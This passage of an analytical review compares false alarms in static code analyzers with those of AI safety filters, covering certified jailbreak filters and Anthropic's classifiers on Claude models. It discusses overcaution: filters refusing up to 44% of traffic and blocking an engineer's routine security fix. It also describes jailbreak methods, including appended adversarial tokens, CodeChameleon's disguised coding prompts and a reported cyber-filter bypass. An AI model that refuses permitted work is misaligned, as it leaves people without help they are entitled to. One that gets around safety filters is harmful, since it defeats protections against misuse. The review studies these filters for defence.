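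Another approach is to discard an alarm only when a sound analyzer has ruled out the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents EVIDENT, a system that does this for Android drivers, the code that controls a phone's hardware. A sound analysis of the whole operating system would be too slow or too imprecise, so EVIDENT uses a language model to write a harness, a small program that sets up the conditions under which the suspicious code runs. The sound analyzer Frama-C/Eva then analyzes the harness to determine whether the error can occur.

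In one of their examples, an audio driver accepts a signed 64-bit number from the user, rejects it if it is above 16, and copies it into a 32-bit variable that limits a loop over a 16-element array. The number −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is negative, but it becomes 17 when cut to 32 bits, so the loop writes past the end of the array. The check looks sufficient, and both an earlier language-model filter and human reviewers overlooked the bug.

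If the model wrote a harness that limited the number to between 0 and 16, Eva would correctly prove the harness safe even though the driver was faulty. EVIDENT therefore makes the harness allow every value of the number's type. It also checks that the harness doesn't narrow that range before the driver's code starts, and that Eva reaches the suspicious operation by following the whole path in the original report. If any check fails, the model can revise the harness, but the alarm stays unless a later version passes.

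The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 alarms, 160 of them false and 40 confirmed bugs. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier filter, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In both, the language model decides whether an alarm is real. All results in the table use GPT-5.5.

| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Bugs lost (of 40) | False-alarm share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 62% |
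| Codex, told to avoid losing bugs | 123 | 11 | 56% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 56% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 59% |

The methods have nearly the same false-alarm share. EVIDENT left more false alarms on the list but kept every bug. With three other models, it also kept every bug but removed fewer false alarms, between 78 and 98. When the researchers let GPT-5.5 make the final decision from the harnesses and Eva's results, the model lost four bugs and removed only 98 false alarms. EVIDENT cost about $0.50 per attempt with GPT-5.5, and each alarm took about ten minutes on average, mostly for Eva's analysis.

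Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not prove the harness preserves every way the error could occur. EVIDENT's record on 40 bugs is therefore a test result, and a sound analyzer could no longer guarantee that it reports every error it checks for if EVIDENT filtered its alarms. The 59% false-alarm share is about twice the level at which Coverity saw problems.

Correcting an analyzer's rules can remove many false alarms without judging each one separately, much as one change to Astrée removed all the SYNC alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) examined 500 false alarms and refined CodeQL's rules to address their causes. The new rules removed over 80% of those alarms, but only about 16% of the false alarms in the full data set. A refinement preserves soundness only if it rules out nothing that can really happen, but the new rules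 also removed 12.5% of the known true alarms. Working without guidance, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code each managed only 14 of 50 such refinements for new false alarms.

### When AI models receive the alarms

Programmers may stop reading warnings from an analyzer that is often wrong, but language models that write code can follow its warnings too readily. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran an analyzer after each line a model wrote. When the analyzer raised an alarm, they removed the flagged code, added the warning to the prompt and let the model continue.

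In one set of tasks, the program had to accept connections from other machines, and the analyzer flagged the setting that allowed this. The models were instructed to follow a warning only if it did not conflict with the task, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models, the share of programs that worked fell from 66% to 48%.

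Models can still benefit from a tool with many false alarms. In another set of tasks, a separate model judged that 39 to 52% of the working programs flagged by analyzers were secure. Even so, the warnings raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Having DeepSeek criticise and revise its own code without an analyzer did almost as well (63.5%) but generated about ten times as much text. The two other models did not benefit significantly from the warnings. They could often make a simple substitution, but they tended to break the program when a fix required restructuring the code.

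Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable and gave them notes from an analyzer, some of them deliberately false. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable version and its repair. When a note falsely claimed that the repaired version lacked a safety check, the models often looked for the check and found it. These false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. But when a note falsely claimed that a vulnerable function had the check, the share of real vulnerabilities the models detected fell by up to 19 percentage points.

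The difference in tasks may explain why false alarms did so much more harm in the first study. A model reviewing code can check an alarm against the code, but for a model writing code, it may be easier to change the flagged line than to justify keeping it. For reviewing models, at least, a false assurance was more dangerous than a false alarm. A sorting model that labels a true alarm false could mislead the next model in the same way.

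Neither study followed coding agents through a long project or varied the share of false alarms to find the point at which alarms stop being useful, so there is no measured figure for agents comparable to the 30% that Coverity reported for people. Telling models to be more careful did not reliably solve the problem Liu and Gao found. They had more success when the model checked each of the analyzer's claims in a separate step and then saw which ones the code contradicted. This raised accuracy by 12 percentage points for one model when it was given false assurances, but the gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

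## Certified filters for language models

When a language model sorts an analyzer's alarms, there is no guarantee that it will keep a particular true one. A certified filter has a guarantee of this kind, though a narrower one than a sound analyzer's.

### What the certificate guarantees

Let f be an ordinary classifier, F the certified filter built around it, and A(x) a defined set of altered versions of a text x. The guarantee is:

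If f flags x, then F flags every text in A(x).

In the simplest case, A(x) contains every text made by appending at most 20 tokens to x. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ such texts, too many to test.

A proof is useful because defences often fail against an attacker who knows how they work. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked four defences, one that rejects gibberish and three that add safety text to the prompt. They added 20 tokens to each of 50 harmful requests, choosing the tokens with full knowledge of the model and the defence. The defended models then refused at most 2% of the requests. With defences that randomly change the prompt, models refused 62 to 88%. But Chen and colleagues think the randomness mostly made successful attacks harder to find, so these rates do not show that few such attacks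 exist.

The certificate covers only alterations in the set. Kumar and colleagues' filter, introduced in the first section, covers added tokens but not replaced ones. The filters Chen and colleagues study cover replaced tokens but not added or deleted ones, and neither approach covers a complete rewording. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested an attack called CodeChameleon, which disguises a harmful request as a coding task and includes a function for decoding it. In their tests with Llama 3.1, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 5% of these prompts.

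It also does not cover harmful texts that f misjudges from the start. Kezins and colleagues looked for such failures in three classifiers they had trained. They took each classifier's internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts, drew boxes around them, and calculated whether the final layer would flag every point in each box. All three classifiers failed, both with one large box and with several smaller ones. A point in a box need not correspond to any real text, but some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes also went unflagged. These texts scored between 0.002 and 0.07, below even the most cautious threshold of 0.13.

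The guarantee covers only inputs x that the underlying classifier f flags, so a filter that flags nothing satisfies it. An analyzer that reports nothing, by contrast, is unsound if the program contains an error. The usefulness of a certificate is therefore limited by f's detection rate.

### Flagging a text if any version is flagged

Kumar and colleagues' filter gets its guarantee from checking shortened versions of each prompt. If an attacker adds seven tokens to the end of a harmful request, the version with the last seven tokens erased is the original request. The filter therefore catches the attack whenever the underlying classifier f would have caught the original.

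A harmless text gets through only if f passes every version. If there are m versions and f wrongly flags each with probability p, the false-block rate can be as high as mp. With p = 0.1% and m = 20, that is 2%. If the errors are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 1.98%. If f wrongly flags either every version of a text or none, the rate stays at 0.1%, however many versions the filter checks.

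The number of versions grows quickly as the guarantee covers more kinds of attack. The table gives the numbers for a 50-token text, with the text itself counted as one of the versions and p = 0.1%.

| Attack covered | Versions to check | False-block rate if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens added at the end | 21 | 2% |
| One block of up to 20 tokens added anywhere | 811 | 56% |
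| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | 20,876 | Almost 100% |

The false alarm rates that Kumar and colleagues measured are much lower than independent errors would suggest. They tested DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained as a classifier, on 120 harmless prompts. Without erasing, the classifier flagged none. When the filter guarded against a block of up to 10, 20 or 30 tokens added anywhere in the prompt, it flagged two prompts (1.7%) in each case. When it guarded against up to six scattered tokens, it flagged one.

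The errors evidently overlapped heavily. Versions of the same text share most of their words, and the researchers had also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts, so it had learned to accept fragments. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster as the number of versions grew. The researchers stopped at blocks of 12 tokens with Llama 2 because it was becoming less accurate and slower.

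These results are encouraging, but two errors in 120 are consistent with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 6%. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, and DistilBERT's training data came from the same collection, so real users' messages may well cause more false alarms.

The method is also slow. Guarding against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on a data-centre processor. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions, which still caught more than 90% of attacks that added tokens at the end. This is faster and can only reduce false alarms, but it gives up the guarantee, much as a bug finder gives up soundness.

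Some false alarms follow from the guarantee itself. If f flags "How do I make a bomb", the filter must also flag "How do I make a bomb shelter", because an attacker could have added the last word. If the guarantee covers words added in the middle, the filter must also flag "How do I make a bath bomb". Making f more accurate does not remove these false alarms as long as f still flags the original question. Airbus could remove false alarms by making Astrée more precise without weakening its guarantee, because that guarantee covered only real errors, whereas the guarantee of a certified text filter requires it to flag some harmless texts.

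### Averaging over random alterations

Another way to build a certified filter is to alter the text at random many times, run f on each version, and flag the original text if the share of versions that f flags reaches a threshold. In one method Chen and colleagues study, each token has a fixed chance of being replaced by a blank, and a second model fills in the blanks before f classifies the text.

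Averaging can hide occasional mistakes. If f wrongly flags 0.1% of the altered versions of a harmless text, the text still gets through easily with a threshold of 50%. But a threshold that high leaves almost no guarantee.

Suppose each token has a 10% chance of being blanked, and f flags 99% of the altered versions of a harmful text. An attacker then replaces one token. In 10% of the versions that token is blanked, so the attack has no effect on them. In the other 90% the attacker's token remains, and we have to assume that f flags none of them. The 1% of versions that f missed before the attack may all be among the 10% where the token is blanked. That leaves at least 9% flagged, so the filter is certain to catch the attack only if its threshold is 9% or lower.

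If the attacker replaces two tokens, blanks cover both in only 1% of cases, and f may have missed exactly those, so the guarantee disappears. In general, if f flags a share s of the altered versions, β is the chance of a blank and the attacker replaces d tokens, the share still flagged is at least

s − (1 − β^d).

More blanks would hide the attacker's tokens more often, but would also hide the words that make the request harmful. Chen and colleagues measured the certified radius, the number of tokens an attacker can replace with no chance of changing the verdict. With Llama 3 as the classifier, the average radius fell from 1.82 tokens with 10% blanks to 0.94 with 50% and 0.12 with 90%.

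Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim much larger radii for a newer, majority-vote method in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, but their proof does not support them. The method keeps a random part of each prompt and hides the rest from the model. They report a median radius of eight tokens when they keep 70% of the prompt. But a single replaced token would then be visible in 70% of the samples, and if it fooled the model each time, the attacker would win the vote. Their theorem states a weaker condition than their proof derives, and the correct condition certifies no replacements at this setting. If they kept 30% of the prompt, the proof could cover one replaced token, compared with the 21 they report.

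Cheng and colleagues also don't report a false-block rate. They measure performance on harmless inputs by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and they give two different figures, 94.1% and 67.9%, for the same 70% setting.

Chen and colleagues preserve a guarantee by using an extremely low threshold. The table shows how the average radius changes with the threshold for three classifiers on 50 harmful prompts. Both methods replace each token with a 10% chance, one with a blank and the other with a random token.

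| Threshold (share of versions flagged) | Average radius, blanks | Average radius, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.01% | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

At the lowest threshold, the filter blocks a text if f flags about one in 22,000 of its altered versions. It would always block the harmless text that f misjudged in 0.1% of versions. Averaging with this low threshold is therefore close to blocking a text if any version is flagged. Chen and colleagues describe Kumar and colleagues' method as a limiting case of their own.

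Chen and colleagues chose the 0.0046% threshold by testing harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. They made 100,000 altered versions of each prompt. If f flags none of them, one can be 99% confident that it would flag less than 0.0046% of all possible versions of that prompt. They observed no false positives, but they say this does not establish a false-positive rate of zero. They had used the same prompts to choose the threshold, and the 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately. They treat the result "not as a general guarantee about benign inputs" but as evidence about the prompts they tested.

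Raising the threshold shrinks the certified radius but can only reduce false blocks. Chen and colleagues do not report false-block rates at the higher thresholds, so we can't tell how large that reduction would be.

They also kept false alarms down by instructing the classifier to label a request safe if its harm was unclear. A vaguely worded harmful request may then get no certificate, because the classifier does not flag it.

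A low threshold is also hard to apply, because the filter can only estimate the share of versions that f flags. If an attack pushed that share down to 0.0046%, a filter that checked 1,000 versions would have less than a 5% chance of finding a flagged one. Chen and colleagues used a million versions of each harmful prompt to calculate their certificates, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight data-centre processors.

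### Comparison with uncertified filters

The fairest comparison is between the same classifier with and without a certificate. On Kumar and colleagues' 120 harmless prompts, which were easy to classify, adding the guarantee against an inserted block of text raised the number wrongly blocked only from zero to two.

Kezins and colleagues' three classifiers show how much the false-block rate can vary even when a filter offers no guarantee against altered texts. The researchers tested each classifier on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts, first with a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error and then with the highest threshold that still caught every toxic text. The table gives the resulting counts, calculated from their published rates.

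| Classifier | Toxic texts missed, balanced threshold | Harmless texts flagged, balanced threshold | Harmless texts flagged, no toxic text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15 | 25 | 83 |
| BERT | 14 | 6 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The two older and smaller models could catch all 100 toxic texts used to set their thresholds only by blocking most of the harmless texts. The Llama classifier caught all 100 without any change. For these filters, the quality of the classifier mattered far more than the one or two percentage points that DistilBERT lost to certification. Even the strictest thresholds guaranteed nothing beyond those 100 texts, and all three classifiers missed some of the 10,000 texts in the larger collection.

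Llama's 3% looks similar to the 2 to 3% that Kumar and colleagues measured for their certified filters, but the two figures come from different sets of harmless texts. Xin and colleagues used a more demanding test for ten kinds of misuse, pairing each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. A filter that reacts only to the topic would block both prompts in a pair. None of the certified filters described here has results on such pairs.

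Many recent papers on filters give only a combined score. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) compares its filter with six others using macro F1, which averages performance on the harmful and harmless classes. The best version of its filter averages 89.3 across eight sets of prompts, and the best of the other six averages 87.8. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, however, a filter could score about 90 while blocking 0%, 10% or 20% of the harmless prompts, depending on how many harmful ones it misses. A company can use such scores to rank filters, but not to work out how many harmless messages a filter would block.

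### Who decides what is a false alarm

Astrée's users could in principle prove whether an alarm was false, because the C standard defines which operations are errors and the only remaining question is whether the program can reach one. Airbus's goal of zero false alarms therefore had a definite meaning.

Text has no equivalent of the C standard. Kezins and colleagues write that harmful behaviour has "no natural specification", and they define it by their collection of toxic texts. Other kinds of harm, such as help with weapons, get no certificate because the collection contains no examples of them. Cheng and colleagues list 20 categories of harm, which include medical and financial advice as well as malware and weapons. A company that wants its chatbot to answer questions about medicines would count many of the blocks in the advice categories as false alarms, though a company that fears liability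 for bad advice might consider them correct.

A written policy would settle some of these cases, but people can also disagree about what a text means. Chen and colleagues consider the request "tell me how to make a bomb" followed by the words "Do not answer this". They say one may reasonably interpret the full request as harmless, but a reviewer who suspects a trick could just as reasonably want the filter to flag it.

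This uncertainty affects how large a guarantee should be. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens an attacker could replace in each of their 50 harmful requests before it might stop being harmful. The average was 2.12, but the average certified radius was 2.76 when they used GPT-4o to restore the blanked-out words. The filter was therefore certain to flag some altered requests that were harmless by the researchers' own estimate, probably because GPT-4o had guessed the missing harmful words from the context.

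A certified filter with a radius of 2.76 is usually considered better than one with a radius of 2.12, but part of the difference consists of guaranteed false alarms. The size of that part depends on the 2.12 figure, which the researchers estimated themselves without having anyone else label the same requests.

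## Anthropic's filters: false-block rates and users' responses

Anthropic has published how often the filters on its Claude models flag real users' messages, and some users have publicly described their reactions. This record, which certified filters lack, makes Anthropic's filters useful for the comparison with static analyzers, even though they have no mathematical certificate.

The evidence that Anthropic's filters catch harmful requests comes from red-teaming. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. But one team found such a jailbreak during a week-long public test in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

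### From 44% to 0.38 percentage points

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the filter should block and allow. A constitution about chemical weapons might forbid help with buying restricted chemicals and permit explanations of school chemistry. A language model writes example requests and answers for each rule, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other scores Claude's answer after each new token and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold.

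One high score is enough to trigger the filter, so a long harmless answer has many chances to cause a false alarm. Kumar and colleagues' certified filter has a similar problem because it checks many shortened versions of each prompt.

The early version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic set it to favour catching attacks. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues do not describe the sample behind this figure or say how many of the refusals were correct. But few people ask a chatbot for help with weapons of mass destruction, so nearly all of the refusals must have been false alarms. The researchers call the rate impractically high. The 3,000 hours of testing therefore showed that a filter was hard to beat when it refused almost half of the traffic.

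Anthropic then wrote a much longer list of harmless topics, trained the classifiers on more varied examples and reset the thresholds. The new filter covered the same subjects and refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. It also stopped more of the attacks from the earlier testing, although the testers had no chance to adapt those attacks to the new filter.

The better-known figure of 0.38 percentage points comes from a narrower filter that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. With the filter, 19 more conversations were refused than Claude refused by itself. Anthropic describes the rise as not statistically significant. But if the researchers scored the same answers with and without the filter, the filter could only have added refusals, so the rise was real. Its size is uncertain, because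 19 cases are consistent with a true rise of about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

This version blocked about 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It also raised the cost of running Claude by an estimated 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds by setting limits on false alarms and then looking for the settings that caught the most attacks within those limits. They allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and a false-block rate of up to 5% on single questions from the same collection. They do not explain why they chose these limits. Google's engineers also started from a limit on false alarms, whereas designers of a sound analyzer start from the guarantee that it misses no error of the kind it checks for.

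False-block rates varied widely by subject. Of 1,000 WildChat queries about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the filter blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase across all users. The filter flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test with graduate-level questions. A chemist could therefore have found the filter a serious obstacle even if most users never noticed it. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so Sharma and colleagues expected the problem to shrink as models improved.

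### Escalating instead of refusing

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a filter that reads the request and the answer together. This filter was harder to fool than the previous design but used about 50% more compute. They then cut compute to well below the previous design's level by splitting the work into two stages. A lightweight first stage checks every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier.

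A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time, but the user still gets an answer if the second stage finds nothing wrong. Anthropic can therefore let the first stage flag far more traffic than it could reasonably refuse. Facebook escalated Zoncolan's doubtful reports to an engineer, but Anthropic's second checker is another model, so it can keep up with a chat service's traffic.

The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a harm score from numbers Claude already calculates as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. Suppose positive scores indicate harm, and 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8. The average is about −1.4, so the probe raises no alarm, whereas a filter that checked each token separately would have raised one.

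In a month of traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. So out of every 10,000 exchanges, the second stage examined about 550 and released all but five. An earlier version, which used a small language model as its first stage, escalated about 10%.

The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second-stage classifier's, so the second stage does not simply overrule the probe. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, and with a threshold of zero the exchange goes through. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier still gives −3, the result is 0.85 and the system refuses. The classifier does not check exchanges that the probe has passed. This design saves money and prevents false refusals, but the second stage cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe misses.

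Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to the computation required. In about 1,700 hours of testing, testers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

### What the published rates measure

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a filter classifies real traffic without acting on the results. It ran on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The measurement covers far more realistic messages than any test set, but it cannot show how users would have reacted to the refusals, because users never saw them.

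| Filter | Subjects covered | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused |
| Improved filter | Same as the prototype | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% refused |
| Chemical-weapons filter | Chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refused |
| 2026 version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% flagged |

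Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused, so it also counts any refusals of harmful queries. Because harmful queries are rare, the false-block rate can hardly be higher than 0.05% and may be a little lower.

The 87% drop is more doubtful because it is measured from the 0.38% reported in 2025. That was a share of conversations, each of which may contain several exchanges and so several chances of a refusal. It also came from a filter with different subjects and thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues built their own system of the older type and report that it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that figure is about a third. Two of their intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The clearest gain was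 in efficiency, since the final system needed only 3.5% as much computing as the older type.

None of these figures gives the share of flags that are false alarms. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful (an invented rate) and the filter caught it, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean 50 flags, 49 of them false. A programmer whose analysis tool had a 98% false-alarm share would probably stop reading its reports, but the filter's 49 false alarms would each fall on a different exchange, and nobody would have to read them as a list.

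### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that covered much more than weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a filter flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. A false alarm therefore usually meant a weaker answer rather than no answer.

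Anthropic had tuned the filters conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and it warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In its early data, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with 0.05%, which is a hundred times lower. If every session had 50 requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a filter, about 5% of sessions would include at least one fallback to the older model.

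The 5% also includes requests that Anthropic rerouted on purpose. The company was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, so it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. A student asking about cell division would have called this a false alarm, although the filter was working as Anthropic intended.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably harmless, and calls them a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin resembles over-approximation, but the designers of a sound analyzer can prove that their over-approximation covers every real error, while Anthropic can only test whether a wider margin catches more harmful requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that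 this would frustrate users.

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to it because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity filter. The order restricted access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much.

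Those extra false alarms may have added little safety. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still had a strong reason to accept the false alarms, because one reported miss had taken its newest model off the market for almost three weeks. Coverity, by contrast, could lose a customer over false alarms.

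In August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. The company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

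When Astrée became more precise, the engineers knew that every alarm it no longer raised had been false, because the analyzer was still sound. Anthropic can't draw the same conclusion about the 85%, because it checked only that the new classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research (research that has both beneficial and dangerous applications). Harmless questions had probably triggered most of the lost fallbacks, but some may have come from requests that Anthropic would have wanted to catch.

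Anthropic made further changes in its next models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report on the release of Opus 5, describes a probe that passes suspicious requests to a second model, similar to the two-stage design above. Opus 5 fell back to an older model on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 did.

### Complaints from researchers and developers

One of Fable 5's safeguards gave users no notice at all. It applied to work on building advanced AI, such as designing systems to train large models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the safeguard would make the model's answers less effective, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations, rather than switch to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect a small percentage of users. The article's criticism concerns the effect on users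 in that group who help others use and understand AI.

A hidden safeguard also makes false alarms harder to find. A researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model failed or a filter interfered, and so has nothing definite to report. Google had a milder version of this problem when Tricorder let programmers hide results. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped hiding the safeguard on 11 June, two days after the release, and began visibly routing the affected requests to Opus 4.8. The change also gave developers a machine-readable reason for each refusal.

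Tech Jack Solutions also says that developers report false alarms on ordinary questions about servers and system settings, but gives no count. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November, describes one case in more detail. A senior engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer had run into such blocks before, including when he wanted to know whether a published attack would work against his own services.

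He turned to GLM 5.3, a model whose published weights let other companies run it. It confirmed the problem, helped him fix it and checked the repair. Programmers at Google could ignore a bad warning and keep using the analyzer, but a user cannot ignore a block. This user did his security work with a competing model, where Anthropic's filters could not prevent misuse.

His post is a single angry account, and people who were never blocked had no reason to write one. But it does show that someone whose job touches on a filtered subject can be blocked repeatedly even when the average rate is low. At least the first block he describes was probably a false alarm by Anthropic's own standard, because the company says its ordinary models can review code and patch known issues. The same reasoning doesn't apply to testing a real attack, because Anthropic asks people who do that to apply for special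 access.

### Verification for security work

Anthropic responds to such complaints by relaxing the filters for people whose identity and work it has checked. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, which replaced a single level in October 2026.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
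| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their registration details and confirm that they follow certain security practices. For Red Team Access they also need evidence of their expertise, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level. Even that level prohibits some activities, such as the mass destruction of data.

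The engineer objected to handing over his passport, waiting several business days and losing any exemption from data storage. The wait should be shorter than he feared if Anthropic meets its two-day target for Defense Access. He was largely right about the data, because the programme normally requires Anthropic to keep participants' data to monitor misuse. An earlier application form for the programme, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose agreements prevented this. By October, organisations with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models could keep it for internal work.

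Verifying users can reduce false blocks without making the filter more lenient towards unverified ones. A request to test an attack may be dangerous from an unverified user and routine from a security firm. When the text doesn't show which it is, a better text classifier can't settle the case.

Some of the burden of false alarms becomes paperwork, however, and the people who can least easily produce certificates or company records may be excluded from work they could do responsibly. Anthropic says that demand has delayed Red Team reviews, and warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked. It gives no figures for how many people have applied, how many it has rejected or how often verified users still meet false alarms. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program offers biologists less restrictive filters on several Claude models.

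### Contractors without biology filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for about 133 million exchanges with contractors, though false alarms were not the stated reason. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's risk report of 14 August 2026. Around 50,000 people used the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback on its models, and the filters ran on none of this traffic.

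A software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use disabled both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious exchanges. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The case is therefore quite different from programmers switching off an analyzer because they are tired of its reports. A mathematical certificate would not have helped, since it covers only the texts that reach the filter.

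Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of the vendors lacked checks that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers. After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people sent during the period for harmful biological content. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, and the other 62 came from elsewhere.

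## What limits the cases suggest for AI filters

The companies in these cases set very different limits on false alarms, and some set none. The table lists who or what receives each alarm, what the alarm does, and the evidence behind the limit.

| Case | Who receives the alarm | What the alarm does | Limit on false alarms | Evidence for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrée at Airbus | Engineer | Holds up the proof until someone settles it | None allowed | Engineers reached zero; checking by hand was slow and unreliable |
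| Coverity | Customer's programmer | Adds a report to a list | Target below 20% of reports; trouble above 30% | One company's experience |
| Google's compiler | Programmer | Stops the build | None allowed | Company rule, with each check tested on the whole codebase |
| Google's code review | Author and reviewer | Adds a comment | 10% effective false positives | Cutoff chosen "somewhat arbitrarily"; most tools stay well below it |
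| Infer at Facebook | Programmer | Adds a comment | No fixed limit; share estimated below 20% | Fix rate near zero overnight, over 70% in code review |
| Pysa at Facebook | Mainly security engineers | Calls for an investigation | No fixed limit; 45% of reports were false | Facebook was happy with the tradeoff |
| BkCheck at Tencent | Developer, then a second reviewer | Requires a check | No fixed limit; at least 76% were false | About ten minutes per check |
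| Kumar and colleagues' certified filter | User | Blocks the request | No fixed limit; about 2 to 3% of harmless prompts blocked | Small tests |
| Anthropic's 2026 filters | User | Stops the answer | Thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of test conversations | No published reason for the figure |
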